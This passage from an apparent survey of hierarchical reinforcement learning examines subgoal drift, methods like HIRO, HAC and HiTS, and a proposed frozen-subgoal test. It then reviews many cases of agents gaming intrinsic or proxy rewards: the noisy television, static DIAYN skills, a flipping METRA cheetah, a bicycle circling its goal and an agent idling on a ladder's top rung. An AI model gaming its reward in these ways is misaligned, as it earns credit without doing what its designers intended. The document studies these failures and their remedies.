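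FuN did well for its time, especially in games with long-delayed rewards. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried 100 random settings and plotted the average of the best five agents. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, FuN solved the first room within 200 million observations and later scored up to 2,600. A recurrent network of about the same size, with no manager, needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points, the score for solving that room, and did not improve again until about 900 million. FuN also scored clearly higher at *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, and about seven times as high as the other agents at *Frostbite*. The recurrent network did better at *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*.

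The researchers also tested three altered versions of the design. One let gradients through from the worker and dropped the intrinsic reward, another used absolute positions instead of directions, and the third trained the worker on intrinsic reward alone. All three did worse than the full agent. The third came closest, but it still fell short, so some of FuN's success came from also giving the worker the game score, which breaks Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding.

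To see what the goals meant, the researchers took each goal in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and found the later state that best matched its direction. The matches clustered at useful waypoints, including the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had picked by hand. In *Seaquest*, they gave the worker one fixed goal for a whole episode. Different goals sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it surface for air. Both analyses are good evidence that the goals had acquired meaning, but neither tracks the same goal through training to check whether its meaning changed.

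### Subgoals without an encoder

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, removed the encoder. In their agent, HIRO, a subgoal is a desired change in the robot's own position and joints. If the manager sets subgoal g in state s, the worker's reward after each step is the negative of the distance between the target, s + g, and the new state, s′. The agent then updates the subgoal to s + g − s′, which keeps the target in the same place.

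Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In Ant Maze it walks round a corridor, in Ant Push it moves a block out of the way, and in Ant Fall it pushes a block into a chasm and crosses on top. The best policies from ten training runs succeeded 99%, 92% and 66% of the time on average. When they put FuN-style learned subgoals into the same agent, all three rates fell to zero. They had to rebuild FuN's components, so this isn't quite a test of the original. Their explanation is that a worker with raw states as subgoals gets a useful reward from the start, while one with a learned encoder gets a useful reward only once the encoder becomes useful.

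Raw states are less practical when the agent sees only camera images, and other researchers have tried to stabilize the encoder instead. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021) adds a penalty for moving a state's vector away from its previous value, with a stronger penalty for states that the encoder already represents well. The method in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) produced a subgoal space for Ant Fall that changed little after 5 million steps, while two older encoders were less stable. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) maps a subgoal space that is still changing between the 4,000th and 6,000th episodes, and treats this as progress because the later map reflects the maze better. The maps use a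 projection that doesn't preserve distances, so they can't show how far any one subgoal moved.

### Relabelling old subgoals

Even without an encoder, a subgoal's results change as the worker learns. This matters most for agents that learn repeatedly from stored experience, as HIRO does to reduce the practice it needs. Suppose the worker once moved only 2 metres when the manager set the subgoal "4 metres east", but now covers the full distance. If the old record is used unchanged, the manager will learn that this subgoal moves the worker 2 metres east, which is no longer true.

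HIRO rewrites the record. It looks for the subgoal g̃ that would make the present worker repeat the recorded actions, by making this sum as small as possible:

sum over the c steps of ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is the recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the present worker would take. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the displacement the robot actually achieved, and eight random variations on that displacement. In the example, it picks "2 metres east", which makes the record accurate for the present worker.

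Relabelling helped on the harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall, though the agent did surprisingly well without it on the others. Nachum and colleagues also tried to stop the drift altogether by training the worker for 2 million steps on random subgoals, then freezing it before training the manager. This version did best on a simple apple-gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to keep learning as the robot reached new places.

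Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, found a gap in the method. Once HIRO has changed "4 metres east" to "2 metres east", the record updates only the value of the new label. The manager learns nothing directly about what "4 metres east" would achieve now, although that is the choice it made and may make again. Their own method, HTB, relies on the fact that the environment's response to a single action doesn't depend on the subgoal. It learns a separate value for each number of steps left before the manager's next choice:

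- With more than one step left, the value is the next reward plus the value of continuing with the same subgoal for one step fewer.
- With one step left, it is the next reward plus the discounted value of the manager's next choice.

HTB learns these values from recorded actions, then evaluates them at the action the current worker would choose, so it can estimate a subgoal's value under the current worker even if the actions were recorded under a different subgoal. In Ant Fall, it succeeded 32.8% of the time after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's version of HIRO.

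That 9.6% is far below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported in the original HIRO paper. Srivastava and Jerath got 5.9% from HIRO on the same task after 5 million steps. Part of the difference may be that Nachum and colleagues counted the best policy from each run, but the gap is large enough that whether a method beats HIRO in Ant Fall depends heavily on which HIRO result it is compared with.

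### Training the manager as if the worker were perfect

HIRO's manager learns about the worker as it is now. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, train the manager as if the worker could already reach every subgoal. Their method is called Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC. In their example, a robot in state s₀ gets the subgoal g₀ and has H = 5 actions to reach it. It ends up in s₁ instead. HAC stores this record for the manager:

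start s₀, subgoal s₁, reward −1, end state s₁

This is called a hindsight action. The record of a failed attempt at g₀ becomes a record of a successful attempt at s₁, the same record that would have resulted if the manager had set s₁ as the subgoal for a perfect worker. Such records stay valid no matter how much the worker changes.

Transitions with replaced subgoals stay valid in HAC only because the manager's reward ignores how the robot got from one place to the next. The reward is −1 for every subgoal until the robot reaches the final goal, and then 0. Liu and Jing point out that if two workers reach the same place, but one collects a reward of 1 on the way and the other collects 10, replacing the subgoal doesn't make their returns interchangeable. For example, a manager trained on HAC's reward couldn't learn that one route to the doorway crosses wet concrete.

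Hindsight actions also hide the worker's limits, because every record shows a success. HAC corrects this by testing some subgoals (30% in the experiments). During a test, the worker acts without random exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the manager gets an extra record with a reward of −H. When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the manager always learned to set subgoals that were too far away to reach in H actions. These subgoals had high estimated values, probably because no record showed them failing. The agent also did worse when the researchers penalised every miss, including those caused by random exploration. They think this led the manager to set subgoals that were too close together.

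Testing only partly solves the problem when a subgoal is within range but the worker hasn't yet mastered it. The manager's estimate for such a subgoal is a weighted average of the hindsight records and the failed tests, and Levy and colleagues expect the hindsight records to dominate. Suppose H is 10 and a route through a sticky door needs four subgoals. Ignoring discounting, the route is worth −3 if every subgoal is reached. The robot has sometimes got through the door during random exploration, but its normal policy can't open it. If nine records in ten come from hindsight and one from a failed test, the estimate is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−10) = −3.7. A reliable route with five subgoals is worth −4, so the manager keeps sending the robot to the door.

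This optimism can help if the worker soon learns to open the door. HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, and agents with three levels beat those with two. However, HAC also used hindsight to cope with rare rewards, and HIRO didn't, so the result is only weak evidence about which treatment of drift is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared both kinds of relabelling on Ant Maze. Both sped up learning, but HIRO's did so more.

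### When the worker gets faster

A manager's plan can also fail because the worker improves. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that has to return a tennis ball. The manager finds a sequence of racket positions that brings the racket to the ball at the right moment. Then the worker learns to reach each position sooner, so the racket arrives before the ball.

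Gürtler and colleagues prove that HAC's hindsight records don't drift if a subgoal specifies the whole state of the world. In practice, a subgoal specifies only the part the robot controls, such as the racket. The same recorded racket position then goes with different ball positions, depending on how fast the worker was at the time.

HiTS adds a time to each subgoal. The worker stays in control for exactly that long, and earns a reward only if it is at the subgoal when the time runs out. This removes the remaining drift from hindsight records, provided the robot doesn't affect the rest of the world. A racket does affect a ball, but only at the moment of contact, and the manager learned to time a subgoal for that moment.

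In the tennis task, HAC at first returned a small fraction of the balls, then got worse after about 1.5 million steps as its worker sped up. HiTS learned to return about 40% within 20 million steps. In a game where the agent must catch a moving platform, HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time and HAC about 40%. Some HAC agents learned to solve the platform game and then lost the ability. HiTS still uses HAC's tests, which bring back a little drift, and its results in both tasks varied a lot from run to run.

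### Preferring predictable subgoals

Srivastava and Jerath's method, Stable Subgoal Selection or S3, steers the manager towards subgoals with predictable results. A network learns to predict the distribution of end states for each state and subgoal. The method then gives each pair a score,

Φ(s,g) = −β × (total variance of the predicted end states)

where β sets how much predictability counts. The manager's reward for a choice is the main reward plus γΦ for the next state and subgoal, minus Φ for the present ones. Over an episode these additions largely cancel, which Srivastava and Jerath use to argue that the best policy for the manager stays the same. If so, S3 can help the manager learn sooner, but it won't make the manager give up a risky subgoal that the main reward favours.

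After 5 million steps, S3 succeeded in 37.4% of Ant Fall episodes, compared with 5.9% for HIRO and none for HRAC, the method S3 builds on. In Ant Push and Ant Maze, the three methods performed too similarly to tell apart over five runs.

A subgoal can drift even when its variance is low. If a worker always stops 2 metres short and later always stops in the right place, the subgoal has drifted by 2 metres, but the variance was zero both before and after the change. The variance also doesn't depend on where the robot ends up, so S3 gives the same score to a subgoal that reliably leads to the doorway and one that reliably leads to wet concrete.

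Srivastava and Jerath come close to measuring drift in a set of plots from Ant Push. After 1 million steps, the end states were widely scattered, and many were in an area from which the ant could permanently block its own path. By 5 million steps, they were clustered tightly near the subgoal and away from that area. But unless the starting state and subgoal were the same in every plot, some of the change could come from the manager's choices.

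### A test with frozen subgoals

A direct test of drift would keep the starting state and the subgoal fixed across checkpoints. Before training is finished, the tester saves a set of these pairs. At each later checkpoint, they run the worker many times from each starting state with its paired subgoal and record where the agent ends up. They should record positions in the world, such as metres from the door, because drift in the encoder would distort any measurements made with it.

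Suppose a delivery robot gets the subgoal that is supposed to mean "go to the doorway", 100 times at each of three checkpoints, with these invented results:

| Where the robot lands | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of the doorway | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| In the doorway | 35 | 88 | 68 |
| On wet concrete | 5 | 2 | 30 |

A simple measure of drift is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns, divided by 100. From A to B it is (50 + 53 + 3) / 200 = 0.53, and from B to C it is (8 + 20 + 28) / 200 = 0.28. Two batches of 100 runs at checkpoint B would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance, so both changes are real. The larger change is an improvement and the smaller one is harmful, so somebody still has to compare the landing places with what the designers wanted.

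Drift can mislead a manager. With the same numbers, and values of 1 for reaching the doorway, 0.5 for stopping short and −1 for landing on the concrete, the subgoal is worth 0.91 at checkpoint B and 0.39 at C. At C, a manager that still relies on what it learned at B will prefer this subgoal to another worth 0.6. HAC's relabelling wouldn't reveal much of this, because it would turn the 30 landings on concrete into 30 successful attempts to reach the concrete. If HAC tested 30% of the subgoals and they failed at the usual rate, it would also penalize about 10 of the 32 misses, but the penalty would be the same for stopping short as for ruining the concrete.

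Swapping parts can help find the cause. If the worker from checkpoint B still lands in the doorway 88 times out of 100 in today's building, the building isn't the cause. If the subgoal is a learned vector, researchers can use the old and new encoders to find the place the vector stands for under each.

### Does drift end when training does?

Drift may be a problem only during training. Levy and colleagues note that the results of the manager's choices become stable once the levels below are close to optimal. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves, as Carvalho and his colleagues do, that feudal learning converges, and it allows each of two levels to affect the other's learning. The proof assumes a finite number of states, actions and subgoals, an environment whose rules never change, data from the current policies,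 and learning at two different speeds. Learning converges to an equilibrium in which neither level could earn more of its own reward by changing alone.

The objection is mostly right for an agent whose networks are frozen before deployment. People can check its subgoals after the last update, and from then on only a change in the environment can alter where a subgoal leads. A badly chosen worker reward would still do harm, but that is a separate fault, and it stays the same long enough for people to find it.

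An agent that never stops learning, such as Sutton's proposed OaK, has no last update. Klissarov and colleagues discuss agents that have to keep adapting because their environment keeps changing, a case the convergence proof leaves out. Freezing the worker would stop most of the drift, but it would limit the agent's ability to keep adapting, which is the purpose of such agents. Freezing also hurt HIRO's performance even in mazes that never changed.

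In these experiments, drift has so far caused agents to fail at their tasks, as when the ant doesn't get across or the racket misses the ball. None of the experiments shows a worker competently pursuing a new and unwanted outcome under an old subgoal, as in the east and north example. That kind of misalignment is plausible because it needs only an encoder that changes and a worker that adapts to the changes, but nobody looked for it in these papers.

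The frozen-subgoal test would need relatively few steps in a simulator. With 200 pairs, 100 runs per pair and 10 steps per run, testing one checkpoint takes 200,000 steps, or 2% of the 10 million that HIRO used for training. On a physical robot that updates itself every night, the test would take far too long, and people would have to choose a few subgoals to check.

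## Intrinsic rewards that can be earned without doing the task

A worker can go wrong even if its subgoals never drift, because its intrinsic reward is only a proxy for something the designers want. They may reward novelty so that the agent explores, or closeness to a doorway so that a robot goes through it. Intrinsic-reward hacking means earning such a reward in a way that doesn't serve the designers' purpose.

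Suppose the manager of a delivery robot sets the subgoal "doorway", and the worker's reward is the similarity between its camera image and a stored picture of the doorway. A worker that learns to park in front of a framed photograph of the doorway has hacked its intrinsic reward. If its wheels slip and it never arrives, its reward is low, and it has failed without hacking its reward. If it reaches the real doorway but the parcel belongs in the basement, the worker achieved its subgoal, but the manager chose the wrong one. If the delivery software counts a parcel as delivered once the robot scans the label, a robot that scans parcels without moving them is hacking the main reward.

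The worker's reward is high both at the photograph and at the wrong doorway, so the reward alone can't be used to distinguish a hack from a badly chosen subgoal. Telling them apart requires an independent measure of whether the robot is achieving the intended purpose, such as its position on a map. In a hack, the intrinsic reward keeps rising with training while the independent measure doesn't improve.

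Some intrinsic rewards leave little room for hacking. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built an agent called h-DQN, in which an internal critic rewards the worker only for reaching the state the manager chose. In one test, the agent starts in the second of six states in a row. The episode ends in the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth and 0.01 if it hasn't. Moves to the left always work, but half of the attempts to move right take the agent left. Ordinary Q-learning ended up earning 0.01, while h-DQN averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even a worker that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state in only one episode out of five. Most attempts therefore fail by chance, but the worker can't earn the intrinsic reward without being in the right state, because the critic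 checks the state itself. Loopholes appear when the reward measures something less direct than the state.

### Novelty and the noisy television

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using an agent's prediction errors as its reward, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is high when the prediction is wrong. Its predictions are good in familiar places, so the reward draws it towards unfamiliar ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the version

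r = ‖f(s,a) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is a list of features of the next image and f(s,a) is the model's prediction of them.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one choice of features, the curious agent scored higher than a random one in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, each broken brick makes a new pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent has a reason to keep the ball in play. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to higher scores because game designers show players new things as they progress.

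Designers reward an agent for prediction errors so that it will learn about its surroundings, but the agent can keep earning this reward when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose a television shows one of 20 equally likely channels at random each time the agent presses a button, and the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. Even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/20, so the agent earns log 20, about 3.0, at every press for as long as it keeps pressing. It earns nothing in a corridor that it can predict perfectly.

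Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, probably because the main reward competed with the television once they had found the goal. The researchers had seen no such effect in the games, which is why they built a maze to produce it. The experiment is good evidence that a curious agent can get stuck this way, but weak evidence about how often it would happen by accident.

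One of the two sets of features should have filtered out noise. A network learned these features by working out which action had led from one image to the next, so they should keep only what the agent can affect. They don't filter out the channel changes made with the remote control, because the agent causes those changes.

Schmidhuber's early remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Watching the television then earns the agent nothing, since the error never falls. Random network distillation, which Burda and others developed in response to the problem, rewards images whose features the agent hasn't yet learned to predict, so a fixed set of channels eventually stops earning reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television with an endless supply of new images could still keep such an agent watching forever. Rewarding rarely visited states works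 in small grids, but it's impractical where the agent hardly ever sees the same image twice. *How to Stay Curious* instead estimates how much of the error is noise that no model could remove.

### Diversity, or fifty ways to be recognisable

An agent can learn skills for later use before it has a task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that rewards skills for being distinguishable from one another. At the start of each episode, DIAYN draws a skill number z at random, and the policy takes z as an input until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, predicts z from each state.

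The reward comes from a standard measure of how much a state reveals about the skill, the mutual information between states S and skills Z. It is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = expected value of [ log p(z|s) − log p(z) ]

The true probability p(z|s) is too hard to compute, so DIAYN puts the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) in its place. On average log q(z|s) can't exceed log p(z|s), so the new expression is never larger than the mutual information, and increasing it raises a floor under the quantity the researchers care about. The part in brackets becomes the reward at each step:

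r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/50. If the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty, q(z|s) is 1 and the reward is log 1 − log(1/50) = log 50, about 3.9. If it can only guess, q(z|s) is 1/50 and the reward is 0. DIAYN also gives a small bonus for random actions, but nothing else about the behaviour affects the reward. A perfectly recognisable skill earns about 3,900 over a 1,000-step episode, whether the robot runs or lies on its back.

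Without the constant log p(z), the reward would be log q(z|s), which is never above zero. Extra steps could then only lower the agent's total reward, so its best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. A robot whose episode ends when it falls over would learn to fall over at once. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the constant to avoid this. With it, the reward is at least zero whenever the discriminator does no worse than chance, so the agent gains by continuing the episode.

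"Diversity Is All You Need" tested its method, DIAYN, on three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to do backflips, flop onto its nose and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive, and some of its skills made it fall over immediately. The four-legged ant learned to jump, turn in place, flip onto its back and walk in curves, though never in a straight line.

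Whether the nose flop is a hack depends on what the reward was for. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted a set of skills that would make later tasks easier, and a set can do that even if some of its skills are useless. They trained a manager to choose among the skills, with each choice lasting 10 steps on a cheetah course with hurdles and 100 steps on an ant course with waypoints. The manager beat several methods that had no learned skills. A manager doesn't have to choose the nose flop, so useless skills are a problem only if there are so many that none of the others helps with the task.

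That can happen, because mutual information takes no account of how different two behaviours are. A robot could stand still in 50 slightly different poses and earn 3.9 per step in each. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, describe such static skills as a common result of this kind of reward. In their method, each skill is a direction z in a learned space, and the reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

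where φ turns a state into a point in that space. Unlike FuN's cosine reward, it depends on how far the agent moves as well as in which direction. Training limits φ so that one time step can move the point by at most 1. If z has length 1, a step straight along z can earn at most 1, a motionless robot earns 0, and a step forward followed by a step back cancels out. The reward for lying still therefore drops from 3.9 to nothing.

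Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around in varied ways from camera images alone. But its reward doesn't depend on how the robot gets from place to place. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated cheetah trained with METRA on images flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. It covered plenty of ground, but on a physical robot such movements could break something.

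### Measuring closeness to a subgoal

Rewarding a worker for being close to its subgoal requires someone to choose how distance is measured. In one example grid, the subgoal is two squares north of the robot. The row between them is a wall with one gap, four squares to the east, so the shortest route takes ten moves: four east, two north and four west. After each move, the worker's reward is minus the straight-line distance to the subgoal, and its rewards are added up over ten moves.

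If the robot stands still at the wall, it gets −2 ten times, for a total of −20. If it takes the route, it moves up to 4.5 squares away before coming back, and its total is about −27.3, even though it finishes on the subgoal. The best policy for this reward is therefore to stand at the wall, and more training will make the worker do so more reliably. The route becomes the better choice if the worker has 14 moves or more, because it gets 0 for each move after it arrives. The route is also better if distance is measured by the number of moves still needed, because standing still then earns −100 and the route earns −45.

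Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, makes the same criticism of HIRO and similar agents, since a straight path to the subgoal rarely exists. Zhang's remedy, G4RL, keeps a graph of the states the agent has visited, with links between states that followed one another. A network learns from the graph to score how well connected two states are, and the worker's reward becomes

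r = −(straight-line distance)² + α × (connection score)

Adding this to HIRO and a related method clearly improved both in simulated ant mazes. The straight-line term remains, though, and in a case like the grid the connection score would have to outweigh it. The graph also treats every link as two-way, so a ledge that the robot can drop from but can't climb looks equally close from above and below.

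G4RL gives the manager a bonus too, for choosing subgoals that seem well connected to the current state. This should discourage it from setting subgoals the worker can't reach. But the easiest place to reach is where the robot already is, so if the bonus were too large, the manager could earn a high reward by setting subgoals that keep the robot there. The bonus was evidently small enough to avoid this in the ant mazes.

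Rewarding progress instead of closeness also has a loophole. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle it, moving closer and then away again, so it kept earning reward without reaching the goal.

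### Treating means as ends

The cyclist's reward treated getting closer to the goal as an end, when it was only a means of reaching it. Marklund and colleagues prove that such mistakes can lead to the worst possible outcome. This contradicts the common hope that they are mild because an agent rewarded for useful intermediate steps will at least take those steps on its way to the goal.

The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and an attempt to move on succeeds with probability ε. Success takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a reward of M, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

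Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The intended policy always moves on. It waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, an average of about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a proxy reward of 1 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
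|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state forever. No policy can get a true reward below −1. The goal's proxy reward is 20 times the intermediate state's, but the agent can collect it only once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the intermediate state would have the same effect.

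The general result concerns proxies that mix up reward and value. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is more than 0 and at most 1. Their theorem concerns the three-state example. However small a minimum degree of conflation one picks, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10, so it is roughly nine parts true reward to one part value.

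Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They haven't proved a theorem for all environments like this, and they expect few real reward functions to fit their exact definition of conflation. They do give an example from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key it needed to complete the level, and completing the level ended the game. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

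Hierarchical agents deliberately reward the worker for reaching subgoals, such as the top of the ladder, that the manager needs only as steps towards its own goal, such as getting the key. In h-DQN this does little damage, because the worker's task ends when it reaches the subgoal and the manager learns only from the main reward. The danger is greater if designers also give the manager a bonus when the worker reaches the top of the ladder, perhaps to speed up learning, because the manager then has a reason to keep sending the worker back there.

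### Potential-based shaping

Designers can often have the faster learning without the damage. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. The designers give every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over K steps, these extra rewards add up, after discounting, to γ^K Φ(s_K) − Φ(s₀), because all the intermediate terms cancel. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started, and γ^K Φ(s_K) approaches zero as K grows, so over a long enough run the extra rewards can't make one policy better than another.

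In the three-state example, suppose the intermediate state has a potential of 2 and the others 0, with no discounting. The agent gains 2 on entering the intermediate state and loses 2 on leaving it. While it stays, it receives only the true reward of −1 per step, so moving on is again the better policy, at 0.19. Similarly, a cyclist whose potential was closeness to the goal would lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding toward it. *BAMDP Shaping* applies the same idea to curiosity, using the prediction error as the potential. The agent then gains reward when it starts watching the television and loses reward when it looks away, but gets no steady reward for watching.

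This is a good reply for an agent that learns a whole task from one reward. It doesn't protect a skill that an agent trains separately and reuses, because the extras cancel only when they are counted over the whole trip. Suppose the top of the ladder has a potential of 1 and the bottom has 0, and the designers train a climbing skill on the extras alone. The skill's count ends at the top, so it includes the gain from climbing but not the later loss from moving on. The skill therefore learns to get to the top, as it would from an ordinary subgoal reward. The designers could deduct the final potential when the skill stops, but then every policy would earn the same total and the skill would have nothing to learn from. If they also include the main reward, as reward-respecting subtasks do, the extras supplement a reward that the skill can learn from. Even then, the guarantee covers only the task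 that supplied the main reward, so it doesn't apply if the agent later uses the skill in a game where the ladder is a trap.

METRA trains skills using only the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, which, apart from the discount, is the change in a potential, φ(s) · z. The total therefore depends almost entirely on where the skill ends up. Going in circles earns almost nothing, and a simulated cheetah that rolls to a place earns about as much as one that runs there.

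### Steering skill discovery with human preferences

Since 2025, several groups have tried to include human preferences about such behaviour in the reward used to learn skills. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) starts from LSD, a predecessor of METRA that rewards skills for covering distance. A person compares pairs of short clips, a network learns a reward that fits these choices, and the method, HaSD, adds this reward to the original one with a weight α. A higher α produces skills that people like better but cover less ground.

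In a circular room with four hazardous areas, a manager learned to reach 1,000 random goals with the finished skills. Neither its reward nor its observations included any information about the hazards. With HaSD's skills, it reached 98.5% of the goals at an average safety cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 with LSD's. The preferences had carried over to a task that did not reward safety. But HaSD needed a lot of feedback, and with only 40 comparisons its skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's.

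Yang and colleagues replaced the human judge with existing AI models. Their method, FoG, keeps METRA's reward if a state looks acceptable and sets it to zero if it doesn't. With camera images, FoG uses an image-and-text model to check whether the picture is closer to "agent stands normally" or to "agent flips over". With numerical states, a chatbot writes the test, such as counting the cheetah as flipped if its angle exceeds 90 degrees. FoG's cheetah covered about as much ground as METRA's and flipped very little.

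Multiplying METRA's reward by 0 removes losses as well as gains, because the reward is negative when the robot moves against its direction. In a closed space, a robot could in principle run forwards upright, roll back upside down without a penalty, and run forwards again for more reward. FoG's cheetah flipped too rarely to have learned this.

The model that scores behaviour can also be wrong. DoDont, another method tested in the same experiments, uses demonstrations to train a classifier to tell good behaviour from bad. The classifier relied on the colour of the ground instead of the cheetah's posture, and gave high scores to unfamiliar bad behaviour. The cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes, half as often as with METRA but far more often than with FoG.

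Comparisons also become inefficient when the agent should learn many kinds of skill, since a choice between two ways of running gives no information about kicking. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask a person to name the behaviour in a clip or mark it as irrelevant. They prove that the chance of learning something about a relevant kind of behaviour from one comparison shrinks in proportion to the number of kinds, while the chance from one label doesn't. Their method, SRSD, assigns an equal share of the skills to each relevant label, and rewards a skill according to the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to its label. This is close to DIAYN's reward, except that the skill has to be recognisable as something a person has named. SRSD's cheetah learned to run and to backflip. FoG was meant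 to prevent the backflip, but in SRSD it was one of the behaviours labelled as relevant. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns skills from the preferences of many people, aiming to preserve the criteria they share when the agent moves on to new tasks.

People's preferences can reintroduce the confusion of means and ends. Marklund and colleagues describe a person who judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Standard preference learning, which HaSD also uses, assumes that only the rewards in the clip matter. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, an agent with this reward stays in the intermediate state whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

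HaSD's main experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because a program replaced the human judge and scored each clip by the true reward. In one further test, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, trained a reward model on them, and got similar results. That test used the circular room, which had no top rung to get stuck on and where the skills only had to travel far and avoid the hazards.

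## Skills that keep running when they should stop

The agent that stayed on the top rung of the ladder was rewarded for staying there. A skill can also keep running after it stops being useful even when its reward is sound, because the situation changes while the skill is running and the agent doesn't choose again until the skill ends.

### Why commit at all

Sticking with a choice for several steps helps an agent explore. Suppose a robot in a long corridor doesn't know where the goal is and picks left or right at random at every step. After 100 steps it is typically about 10 steps from where it began, because most of its moves cancel out. If it keeps to each choice for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) saw this benefit in a grid of rooms. Agents with skills for walking to the hallways reached the goal much sooner than an agent with only single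 moves, even on the first attempt.

Once the agent has learned its environment, the same persistence hinders it. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* that, with a given set of imperfect skills, ending the skills more often improves the agent's final behaviour but slows its learning. Ending skills early during learning can also leave the agent unable to follow a coherent course for more than a couple of steps. Their algorithm, Q(β), lets skills run long while the agent gathers experience, then uses that experience to learn what the agent should do if the skills ended sooner.

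### Ending a subtask and taking back control

Terminating a skill ends its subtask and stops the counting of its reward, while interrupting it only returns the choice of what to do next to a higher level. Programmers often use a single stopping rule for both, which causes problems if the agent is still learning the skill.

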